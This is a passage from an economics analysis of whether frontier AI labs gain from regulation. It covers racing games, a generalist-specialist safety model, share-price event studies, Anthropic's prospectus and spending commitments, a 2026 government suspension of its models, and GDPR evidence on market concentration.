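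Suppose, then, that the large firm launches one major model a year and loses $50 million in profit for each week of delay. It benefits from the law if

gain from weaker competition > compliance cost + weeks of delay × weekly loss

The table shows its net gain or loss with a compliance cost of $50 million.

| Delay | Weaker competition is worth $200 million | Worth $500 million | Worth $1 billion |
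|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$150 million | +$450 million | +$950 million |
| 3 weeks | $0 | +$300 million | +$800 million |
| 9 weeks | –$300 million | $0 | +$500 million |
| 13 weeks | –$500 million | –$200 million | +$300 million |

For comparison, a 1% price increase would bring this firm $500 million. A law that requires only documents and audits, and that small firms also have to obey, could easily benefit the firm. A law that requires government approval before release hurts the firm unless approval is quick or the competition it removes is very costly to the firm. With four major launches a year instead of one, even a three-week wait would cost $600 million a year, more than the gain in the middle column.

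These numbers assume that competitors don't have to wait. If they did, the weekly loss might be only $10 million, and a 13-week review would cost $130 million instead of $650 million. A firm could therefore ask for a rule that binds everybody just to reduce its own losses, without wanting to drive out startups.

### Why two rivals may want the same rule

Suppose two leading labs must each choose to be careful or fast. Their profits, in arbitrary units, are as follows, with Lab A's first.

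| | Lab B is careful | Lab B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A is fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If lab B is careful, lab A earns 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A goes fast either way, and B does too for the same reason. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab earns 2 when both could have earned 3 by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each lab earns more by breaking it.

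A fine of more than 1 for going fast is enough to make both labs careful. With a fine of 1.5, a lab that goes fast alone makes 2.5, less than the 3 it makes when both are careful. If both go fast, each makes 0.5, less than it could make by being careful. Both labs are therefore careful, and each earns 3 and never pays the fine. A fine of 0.5 leaves them worse off than no fine at all, because they still go fast and each ends up with 1.5. So a lab could sincerely oppose a weak law and support a strict one.

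The rule must also cover both labs. If it binds only A, then A makes 1 and B makes 4, and A would rather have no rule. An American lab that supports strict regulation at home may therefore withdraw that support if it thinks a Chinese competitor will ignore the rules.

The table shows the labs' profits but not the effects on the public, which is a serious omission. The same profits of 3 each could come from having fewer accidents, or from improving products more slowly and no longer needing to cut prices, in which case the government is enforcing a cartel for the labs. A lab's view of small firms may reveal more about its motives. If it worries about an equally advanced rival, it needs the law to bind that rival and usually loses little if startups are exempt, but if it wants to get rid of startups, it needs the law to apply to them.

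The dilemma also depends on the ranking of the payoffs. If the payoff for going fast alone were 2.5 instead of 4, each lab would be careful as long as it expected the other to be careful too. The labs would then need reassurance more than punishment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the dominant choice, partly because one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers are consistent with both games, since in each the labs do better when both are careful than when both go fast.

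Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, build a model in which the ranking depends on the danger. Two firms develop a technology, and each advance by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see at once when the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain point. If each takes long enough to find out, both may keep going until the disaster happens. In that case, a law that lets labs check on each other could achieve much of what a mandatory pause would.

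*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same economists, allows firms to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading AI model gets ahead of it. For example, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race, and that safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Keeping level with safety research lowers their profit growth to 5% a year. If the annual chance of disaster is constant whenever they are ahead of safety research, both firms are better off holding back when that chance exceeds 5%.

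Both firms would be better off holding back, but they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the danger is low, either pattern can last when it is moderate, and only holding back can last when it is high. Firms should welcome a law most when the danger is moderate, because it could move them from racing to holding back. When the danger is low, they would have to be forced to hold back, and the public might still want to force them, because the model counts only the firms' own lost profits. Holding back also becomes harder if a lab can hide its progress until it releases a model.

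*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older and simpler model with a less comfortable result. Several teams each decide once, at the same time, how much safety to give up for speed. The team that ends up furthest ahead wins everything, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. Suppose that two teams know each other's abilities, that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, and that giving up all safety is worth 1 unit of ability. A leader that is 0.3 ahead in ability then chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With any more safety, the other team could cut its own safety, overtake the leader and still have some chance of success. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

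In this model, a rule that holds back the second team protects the leader and also makes everyone safer. A minimum level of safety for both teams would also make everyone safer, without favoring either team. But the result requires a race with a single finish and a single prize, whereas so far the leading labs have repeatedly overtaken one another and all kept selling their products.

A firm's interest in regulating its rivals also depends on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful development is slower and more expensive, but only the careless developer faces the risk. A careful firm then has less reason to want its rival regulated than it would if one accident could ruin both. Competition can still push people toward risk when they bear it themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants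 repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but added to a personal risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%. The opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, in addition to the participants' own taste for risk. Because the participants were individuals playing a game, firms with boards and legal departments may behave differently.

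### When one company builds on another's model

Labs also depend on the businesses that adapt their models, and a rule can shift costs between the two. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a generalist, which makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which turns it into a product such as a medical chatbot. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue. The generalist then builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist can improve it further. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

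In the simplest version, customers pay in proportion to the safety of the finished product, and each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. If g is the safety of the generalist's model, s is the safety of the final product and they split the revenue equally, their profits are

generalist: s/2 – g²

specialist: s/2 – (s – g)²

| Rule | Safety of the model | Safety of the product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
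|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25 to safety. The weak rule in the second row requires slightly less safety than the product already has. Because the specialist must now reach 0.49 whatever happens, the generalist spends nothing on safety and leaves it all to the specialist. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it stays, but it has no reason to exceed the minimum. The product becomes less safe, and the generalist makes about 31% more.

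With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. At the bottom of that range, the product loses a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the generalist prefers not to change its behavior. Above 0.5, the rule can't backfire as long as the product still gets made. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split under the 0.49 rule, the generalist gets about 88% of the revenue and the specialist makes no profit. So a weak rule on the businesses that use AI can also protect a dominant lab, by moving its costs onto its customers.

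In the third row, safety doubles and both companies make a third more. They don't do this voluntarily, because the specialist moves last. Once the generalist had built a model with safety of 0.5, the specialist could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5 and make 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The generalist would then make only 0.125, less than it makes without an agreement. It foresees this, so it doesn't invest. The law makes the specialist's promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation.

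The minimums can also be too high. If the specialist's minimum is always twice the generalist's, both companies gain when the generalist's minimum is between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75, they would rather have no rule, and at 1 they make no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets some, at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires and at least one pair of slightly higher minimums helps both companies. The proofs assume quadratic costs, revenue that rises with safety, and a regulator that can measure safety and enforce the minimum. They cover only safety, but both effects also appeared when the researchers solved 49,686 examples in which companies invest in performance as well. If customers wouldn't pay for safety, perhaps because other people suffer the harm, the companies would no longer jointly gain from stricter rules,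 although the public might need those rules more.

The model also has only one generalist. A specialist that could switch to another lab might refuse to do all the safety work, so a weak rule would be most useful to a lab whose customers cannot switch.

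## Evidence from investors: share prices and company filings

In theory, a dominant firm can profit from either light or strict rules, depending on numbers that outsiders rarely see. Investors have a strong motive to estimate those numbers because they lose money when they guess wrong, and share prices reflect their estimates. Public companies must also disclose risks to investors, and their filings contain contracts and revenue figures that are otherwise hard to find.

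### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons, so the researcher first works out how the share normally moves with the market. The usual formula, from *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), is

abnormal return = actual return – (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The researcher estimates both from about a year of earlier prices. If α is zero and β is 1.2, the share should rise 1.2% when the market rises 1% on the day of the news. If the share rises 3% instead, the abnormal return is 1.8%, or $9 billion for a company worth $500 billion. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, since investors can take a while to work out what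 a law means.

The change in a company's share price reflects the full effect of a law only if the news is a surprise. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 billion and investors think it is 70% likely to pass. They will already have marked the company down by $7 billion, so its value falls by only another $3 billion when the law passes. A researcher who looked only at that fall would underestimate the law's cost. If a governor vetoes the law instead, the company's value rises by $7 billion.

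A study also needs a date around which nothing else important happened to the same companies, and the companies need listed shares. No share-price study has yet measured OpenAI or Anthropic directly, because OpenAI was private throughout the years that the existing studies cover, and Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, won't have a full year of prices to estimate from until late 2027.

Even the platforms are hard to study, because there are so few of them. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from day to day, chance alone produces swings of about 4.7 points over ten days (1.5 × √10). For a $3 trillion company, that is about $140 billion, so an event study would probably miss the effect of a law that cost the company $50 billion. Researchers can remove much of this noise by averaging across hundreds of companies, but too few companies build frontier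 AI to do that here.

The biggest AI companies also distort the market index used to calculate abnormal returns. AI stocks accounted for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If AI stocks make up 40% of the market, every β is 1, and a new law cuts their value by 5% without affecting other stocks, the market falls 2%. The AI stocks then show an abnormal return of –3%, and the other stocks appear to have gained 2%. The 5-point gap between the two groups is still correct. Most studies of AI should therefore compare companies with more and less exposure, although the gap alone doesn't show whether one group lost or the other gained.

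### Europe's proposal and Biden's order

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, is an event study of share returns around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Firms with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than other firms. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, and for firms with a stable and concentrated EU business or earlier compliance experience. Differences in size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the effect.

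The paper calls this advantage "jurisdictional capital", meaning that experience in a regulatory environment helps a firm cope with the next rule. Later revenue figures provide some evidence that investors were right. Firms that were embedded in the EU and expanding in AI later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their peers were less embedded.

This is good evidence that a strict rule can help some firms against others, but weaker evidence for the usual argument that size protects incumbents. A mid-sized German manufacturer with an AI team could gain from such a rule, while a much larger American company with little business in Europe might not. Google may benefit both from its enormous size and from its years of dealing with European regulators.

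The finding is also relative, so the better-placed firms may have lost value, only less than the others. The 2021 proposal, published 19 months before ChatGPT's release, had little to do with frontier AI. It concentrated on how companies use AI, for example in hiring or lending, and EU legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later.

Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, a rule that dealt more directly with frontier models. Shen measured each company's exposure to AI by the share of AI terms in its conference calls with financial analysts, sorted companies into five groups by exposure, and compared the top and bottom groups over the ten trading days after each of four events.

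| Event | Return of most exposed fifth minus least exposed fifth | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's election, November 2016 | –0.75% | –0.89 |
| Biden's election, November 2020 | –0.27% | –0.45 |
| ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | +1.49% | 2.72 |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | –1.84% | –2.49 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. So the two elections had no detectable effect, while the order seems to have hurt companies that talk a lot about AI. The estimate for the order is rough, and any loss from 0.4% to 3.3% would fit the data.

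The effect of the order shrank when Shen removed the largest fifth of companies, and the effect of ChatGPT's launch shrank when Shen removed the smallest fifth. Shen concludes that large companies already using AI stand to lose more from regulation, while small companies just starting with it stand to gain more from new technology. These results are the most direct share-price evidence for the view that the biggest firms profit from light rules.

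This evidence is limited for several reasons. The order's reporting duties for models applied only above 10²⁶ operations, which no known model had then reached, so it imposed almost no immediate cost. If the order moved share prices, investors must have taken it as a sign of stricter rules to come. The ten days also included a Federal Reserve meeting, a strong market rally and OpenAI's first developer conference. Shen weighted companies equally, so Microsoft counted for no more than a small software firm that mentions AI on its calls, and a gap between thousands of such companies is weak evidence about four platforms.

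Shen also found that from 2009 to 2024, among portfolios dominated by large companies, those more exposed to AI earned 0.67 to 0.99 percentage points a month more, after standard adjustments for risk. Shen attributes this to investors demanding higher returns for the risk of regulation, which would make it more expensive for these companies to raise money, by 8 percentage points a year or more. But large AI companies may instead have done better than anyone expected in those years. Shen therefore also used option prices, which reflect what investors expect in advance, and found a smaller premium of 0.45 to 0.73 points a month. The effects were mostly insignificant under another method that corrects for missing risk factors.

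### A month without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority banned ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later. Few people expected the ban and it applied in only one country, so it makes a better experiment than most laws. Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes their results in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.

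During the ban, Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than the matched European companies, or 9.2% worse after adjusting for industry. A strategy of buying the most exposed companies and selling the least exposed lost 1.5% over three days and 5.48% over the 20 trading days of the ban. Young and small companies suffered more, with differences of about 6.8% and 7.1%. Financial analysts in Italy produced forecasts 29% less often than foreign analysts following the same companies, though some may have got around the ban with a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

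These companies use AI, but none of them built ChatGPT, and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. The results therefore measure what customers lose when a regulator takes away a tool, but do not show whether OpenAI or Microsoft lost much. They suggest that smaller customers can find it harder to replace a tool, which is a point against rules that suddenly make models unavailable.

The effect is surprisingly large. A company worth 15 times its annual profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it made no profit for a month. A loss of 8.7% equals nearly 16 months of profit. Investors must have feared a much longer or broader restriction, or something other than the ban was pushing these shares down. The ban also made it harder for investors to analyze companies, as Mirova points out, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. These effects may have caused some of the fall.

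### New models and unclear policy

If losing access to AI hurts the companies that use it, the release of a new model should help them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tests this with releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over five days around these releases, the shares most sensitive to AI outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it. Releases by other developers had smaller effects.

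So investors in a broad set of companies gain when frontier AI advances. They would not necessarily lose much from a short safety review, because a delay postpones most of the gain. If a 0.9% gain arrived a month late, an investor who discounts the future at 10% a year would lose less than a hundredth of a percent of the shares' value. The lab could lose far more because a competitor might take its customers in the meantime, whereas a company that only buys AI can buy from that competitor.

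The economist Yanhui Shen (2026) studied which kinds of AI news investors care about in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* Shen sorted the themes of 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles on AI risk, published between 2016 and 2025, into risk categories. Four had enough coverage to test: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm. Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to returns. Shares that moved most with such news earned about half a percentage point a month more than shares that moved least.

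The biggest peaks in the misinformation category came with news about policy, including the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and state laws, so the category may not really be about misinformation. Shen suggests that such news makes policy clearer. Companies that do well when policy becomes clear do badly when it is unclear, and investors want a higher return for taking that risk. Companies that invest heavily were more exposed, which makes sense if they have to commit money before they know the rules.

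Shen formed this interpretation after seeing which articles accounted for the peaks, so it is more a hypothesis than a tested finding. If it is correct, a company's managers could reasonably prefer a strict but settled national law to years of argument over a lenient one. The study can't establish how investors view catastrophic accidents, because system failures were a separate category with too little news coverage to produce a factor.

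### Events that nobody seems to have measured

No published study appears to have measured how share prices responded to three more relevant events: the veto of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and the federal executive orders of 2025 and 2026. This is a serious gap. The veto in particular looks like a useful experiment because Governor Gavin Newsom issued it on Sunday, September 29, 2024, when the market was closed. But the veto removed a weaker threat than the original bill had posed. Fortune (2024) reports that amendments had already made clear that a company would be punished only if its model harmed the public.

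President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, as many investors expected. The next day he announced a huge data-center project with OpenAI's chief executive, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell over DeepSeek's cheap model. A ten-day window would include all three events.

News of the June 2026 order came out in stages. Reporters learned of the earlier 90-day version in late May. The White House then canceled the signing at the last minute, reportedly after direct lobbying by technology executives, and published the weaker 30-day version a little more than a week later, according to Sherwood News. By then, share prices probably already reflected most of the news. A researcher could study all three dates and check whether platforms' share prices rose when the signing was canceled, but would still have only a handful of relevant companies.

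### What companies tell their shareholders

Listed US companies must describe the risks to their business in an annual report called a 10-K. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports for mentions of AI. The share of companies listing an AI risk rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so a good part of the increase comes from companies that barely use AI.

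The researchers also read the warnings of 50 companies more closely. Legal and competitive risks were the most common themes, and many warnings were generic or lacked detail on how the company was addressing the risk. The ten largest technology companies had about 21 sentences on AI each, compared with nine for companies picked at random. The difference may be because they face more risk or only because they employ more lawyers.

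Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all warn shareholders that new AI laws could raise their costs or restrict their products. These warnings don't prove that the companies want light regulation, because a risk section lists only what could go wrong. If Microsoft expected a licensing law to ruin its smaller competitors, it would still have to list the cost of the license, but it would have no reason to mention the competitors. The warnings show that strict rules would burden large firms, which hardly anyone disputes, but they leave out any benefit those firms might get from weaker competition.

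A warning also takes little effort to include, and it helps a company's defense if something bad happens and shareholders sue it for having hidden the danger. This incentive does not always produce full disclosure, however, and a company may say too much about remote dangers while saying too little about awkward ones. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research showing that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators forced them to do better.

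### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public for the first time. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's prospectus devoted 38 of its more than 250 pages to risks. Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common.

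Anthropic warns investors that an incident involving any frontier AI, even if its own models do no harm, could bring public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business. This shared risk gives a lab a selfish reason to want its competitors regulated. But because a sweeping response could also hurt the lab, it would do best with rules that prevent accidents without restricting its business too much, adopted before the public becomes alarmed.

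Anthropic also warns that its public position on AI safety could make it a political target and bring "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). David Sacks charges that the company talks about safety to win favorable rules. If he is right, the strategy also carries risks that the company's lawyers thought large enough to disclose. The warning doesn't refute the accusation, since a risky strategy can still succeed. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, so it has a commercial reason to hold this position whatever Congress does.

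Anthropic's warning about insurance is more revealing. The company says it may not be able to insure itself adequately against lawsuits over harm from its models. It adds that losses from a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". If neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay, the victims would bear the rest, so the company is describing an externality that it would cause. The warning also poses a problem for R Street's proposal to let insurers govern AI safety, because insurers have little influence over a risk they won't cover.

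Readers of Anthropic's S-1 disagree about its tone. News reports focused on its mention of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger and tried to sound as normal as possible. On this reading, Anthropic would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort, much as a lab in the prisoner's dilemma would. The company also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use its own models to build better ones.

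### What the AI companies have promised to spend

The figures in a prospectus are better evidence than the warnings, because executives can end up in court over a false number and figures can't be filled in with standard wording, as warnings can. Anthropic's most important figures concern its computing contracts. Besides its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, which owns the competing Grok models, up to $120.5 billion under contracts that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

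Sources give very different totals. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with seven named suppliers, while The New Republic repeats a lower figure from the Wall Street Journal.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts Anthropic can't cancel | The New Republic |
| About $637 billion | Computing contracts with seven named suppliers | Kahawatungu |
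| About $800 billion | Computing commitments | thezvi |
| About $895 billion | Purchases and leases, nearly all for computing | The Tech Portal |

The totals probably differ partly because they include different things. The highest figure also comes from an updated filing in November. All of these totals are far larger than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

The monthly payments matter more for regulation than the totals. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI alone about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, which was about $5.6 billion. Anthropic would still owe this money if a regulator stopped it from selling its best models, so its managers have a strong reason to resist any rule that could keep a finished model off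 the market.

By contrast, suppliers such as Amazon and SpaceXAI collect rent under any contract Anthropic can't cancel, whether or not its models are on sale, as long as it can pay. A short halt in sales would cost them resale fees and perhaps some of the value of their shares, but little rent. The rent would be at risk only if the halt lasted long enough to threaten Anthropic's survival.

Anthropic's spending commitments would make a delay painful, but the delay would probably have to last a long time to ruin the company. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which about $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu. It has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, enough to pay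 SpaceXAI's full monthly bill for three and a half years.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company turned both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale.

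The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Ban Sparks Global Concern* reports a different account from Sacks, who said that officials first asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

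The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Clears Major IPO Hurdle As US Lifts Export Controls*). Anthropic has not published the revenue it lost, but its second-quarter figures allow a rough upper limit. Revenue averaged $127 million a day, or about $2.3 billion in a typical 18-day period. The true loss must have been well below that, since most customers could keep using older models and Fable 5 had been out for only a few days. If the halt cost 10% of revenue, the loss was about $230 million.

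Even a loss of 1%, or $23 million, would be more than seven times the largest fine under Illinois's frontier AI law. So for a lab with billions in revenue, the power to stop a sale is a far stronger threat than the penalties states have adopted so far. Several proposals in Congress would give the government some version of that power by statute.

Investors don't seem to have panicked. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and on June 30 a private market for its shares valued it at $1.08 trillion. Private shares trade rarely and Anthropic was growing very fast, so these prices can't isolate the effect of the halt, and they might have risen more without it. Investors may also have expected a quick settlement. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), predicted that the two sides would make up within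 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that the damage to the company's reputation could be significant whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus lists the halt alongside two earlier setbacks: the president's order in February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

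Amazon's part in the affair shows how far the interests of a platform and a lab can diverge. Roytburg relays media reports that Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and that the company took it to the White House, though some reports say it went to Anthropic first. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic, and that stake had contributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. The known facts are consistent with sincere alarm at Amazon, but also with commercial self-interest. Amazon sells competing models, and Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argued that a setback for the leading lab does little harm to a company in that position.

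The halt also hurt others. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode pointed out that defenders use the same models to find flaws in their own code. Linthicum expected some foreign customers to switch to suppliers in their own countries, and thought OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. Anthropic's accounts do not include these harms, and would not have included the harm from a successful attack.

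The halt is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary safety review. It removed a product that customers had already started using, with no notice, and it applied to one company while its competitors kept selling. A review before launch, with a deadline and the same rules for every lab, would probably cost much less per day. The episode does show that the government can restrict a company even when the law is light. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Yet when the halt ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had gone through an approval process without a published standard or a deadline. A lab that expects more of the same could reasonably prefer a strict law that sets a standard and a deadline.

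## Evidence from earlier digital laws

Share prices reflect what investors expect a law to do. Measuring its effects on large and small firms takes years of data, and no frontier AI law has been in force that long. The best substitute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began enforcing on May 25, 2018. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see, correct and delete their data. Companies that break these rules risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is larger.

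The law applies to companies anywhere that target people in the EU, so researchers struggle to find similar companies that it didn't affect. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, names this as a central difficulty. He finds that most but not all of the research reports harm to firms, and that there is also evidence of some real privacy gains.

### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

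Most websites use outside vendors to place ads, count visitors or play videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France. A week after the GDPR deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline.

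Smaller vendors lost the most. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose 17% overall but fell 6% among vendors other than Google and Facebook.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site after one week | Concentration after one week | Vendors per site after 27 weeks | Concentration after 27 weeks |
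|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | –15% | +17% | 0% | +1% |
| Advertising | –24% | +25% | –6% | +6% |
| Hosting | –10% | +2% | +5% | –2% |
| Audience measurement | –11% | +6% | –2% | 0% |
| Social media | –12% | +4% | –3% | –4% |

A firm can gain market share and still lose business if the market shrinks. The two largest advertising vendors increased their combined share from 18.7% to 21.7%, but the number of vendors per site fell by 24%, which implies that the top two lost about 12% of their placements and the other vendors lost about 27%. The top two could have made up for this by charging more, but Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices.

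They also had no comparison group, only the same websites before and after the deadline. A before-and-after comparison is fairly convincing for a sharp drop within days, but less so for changes months later. Vendor use had grown about 6% in the year before the law. If it had kept growing at that rate, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December instead of 14.6, so the recovery was not quite complete.

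Weak enforcement may also partly explain the recovery, since regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. Regulators criticized advertising vendors most, and in advertising both the drop and the extra concentration partly lasted. Stricter enforcement might have made the law's effects last longer.

The websites chose which vendors to keep, and they may have favored a big company because they trusted it to follow the law or liked its product better. A small vendor could therefore have lost its customers even if it had paid for perfect compliance, so the usual explanation for such a result, that small firms can't afford to comply, may not fully account for this one.

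### The apps that disappeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report much larger effects. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or about a third, in 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

The apps that left had few users, so their loss did little harm. The missing new apps may have mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. This suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that many future successes never got built. Janßen and colleagues put these numbers into a model of the app market and estimate that consumers would lose about 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run. That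 figure leaves out the value of better privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think a cleanup by Google caused the loss of apps that the study attributed to the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large purge of outdated ones. In late March 2018, two months before the GDPR applied, more than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, about as many as before. Europe also accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law eliminated a third of the apps.

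This criticism is strong for app exits but weaker for entry, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But entry on both platforms began to fall before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing everywhere, and nobody can separate these explanations without a group of unaffected apps.

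A survey of 650 German developers by the same economists suggests a smaller effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had quit, so the true effect was probably larger, but the results still make it doubtful that the law removed a third of all apps.

### Profits by firm size

If a fixed cost hurts small firms more, the effect should show up in their profits. Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, tested this using the accounts of 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU. Industries that sold more to European consumers were more exposed to the EU's privacy law, so they checked whether profits in those industries diverged from profits in less exposed ones after 2018.

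Across all industries they found no clear effect. Among technology firms, greater exposure went with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales. Wage bills and one-off expenses rose, but ordinary operating costs didn't, as one would expect if the main burden was a single round of new systems and staff. The effect was no longer statistically significant from 2019. That could mean it faded, but the database also has only about half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years and almost none for 2020.

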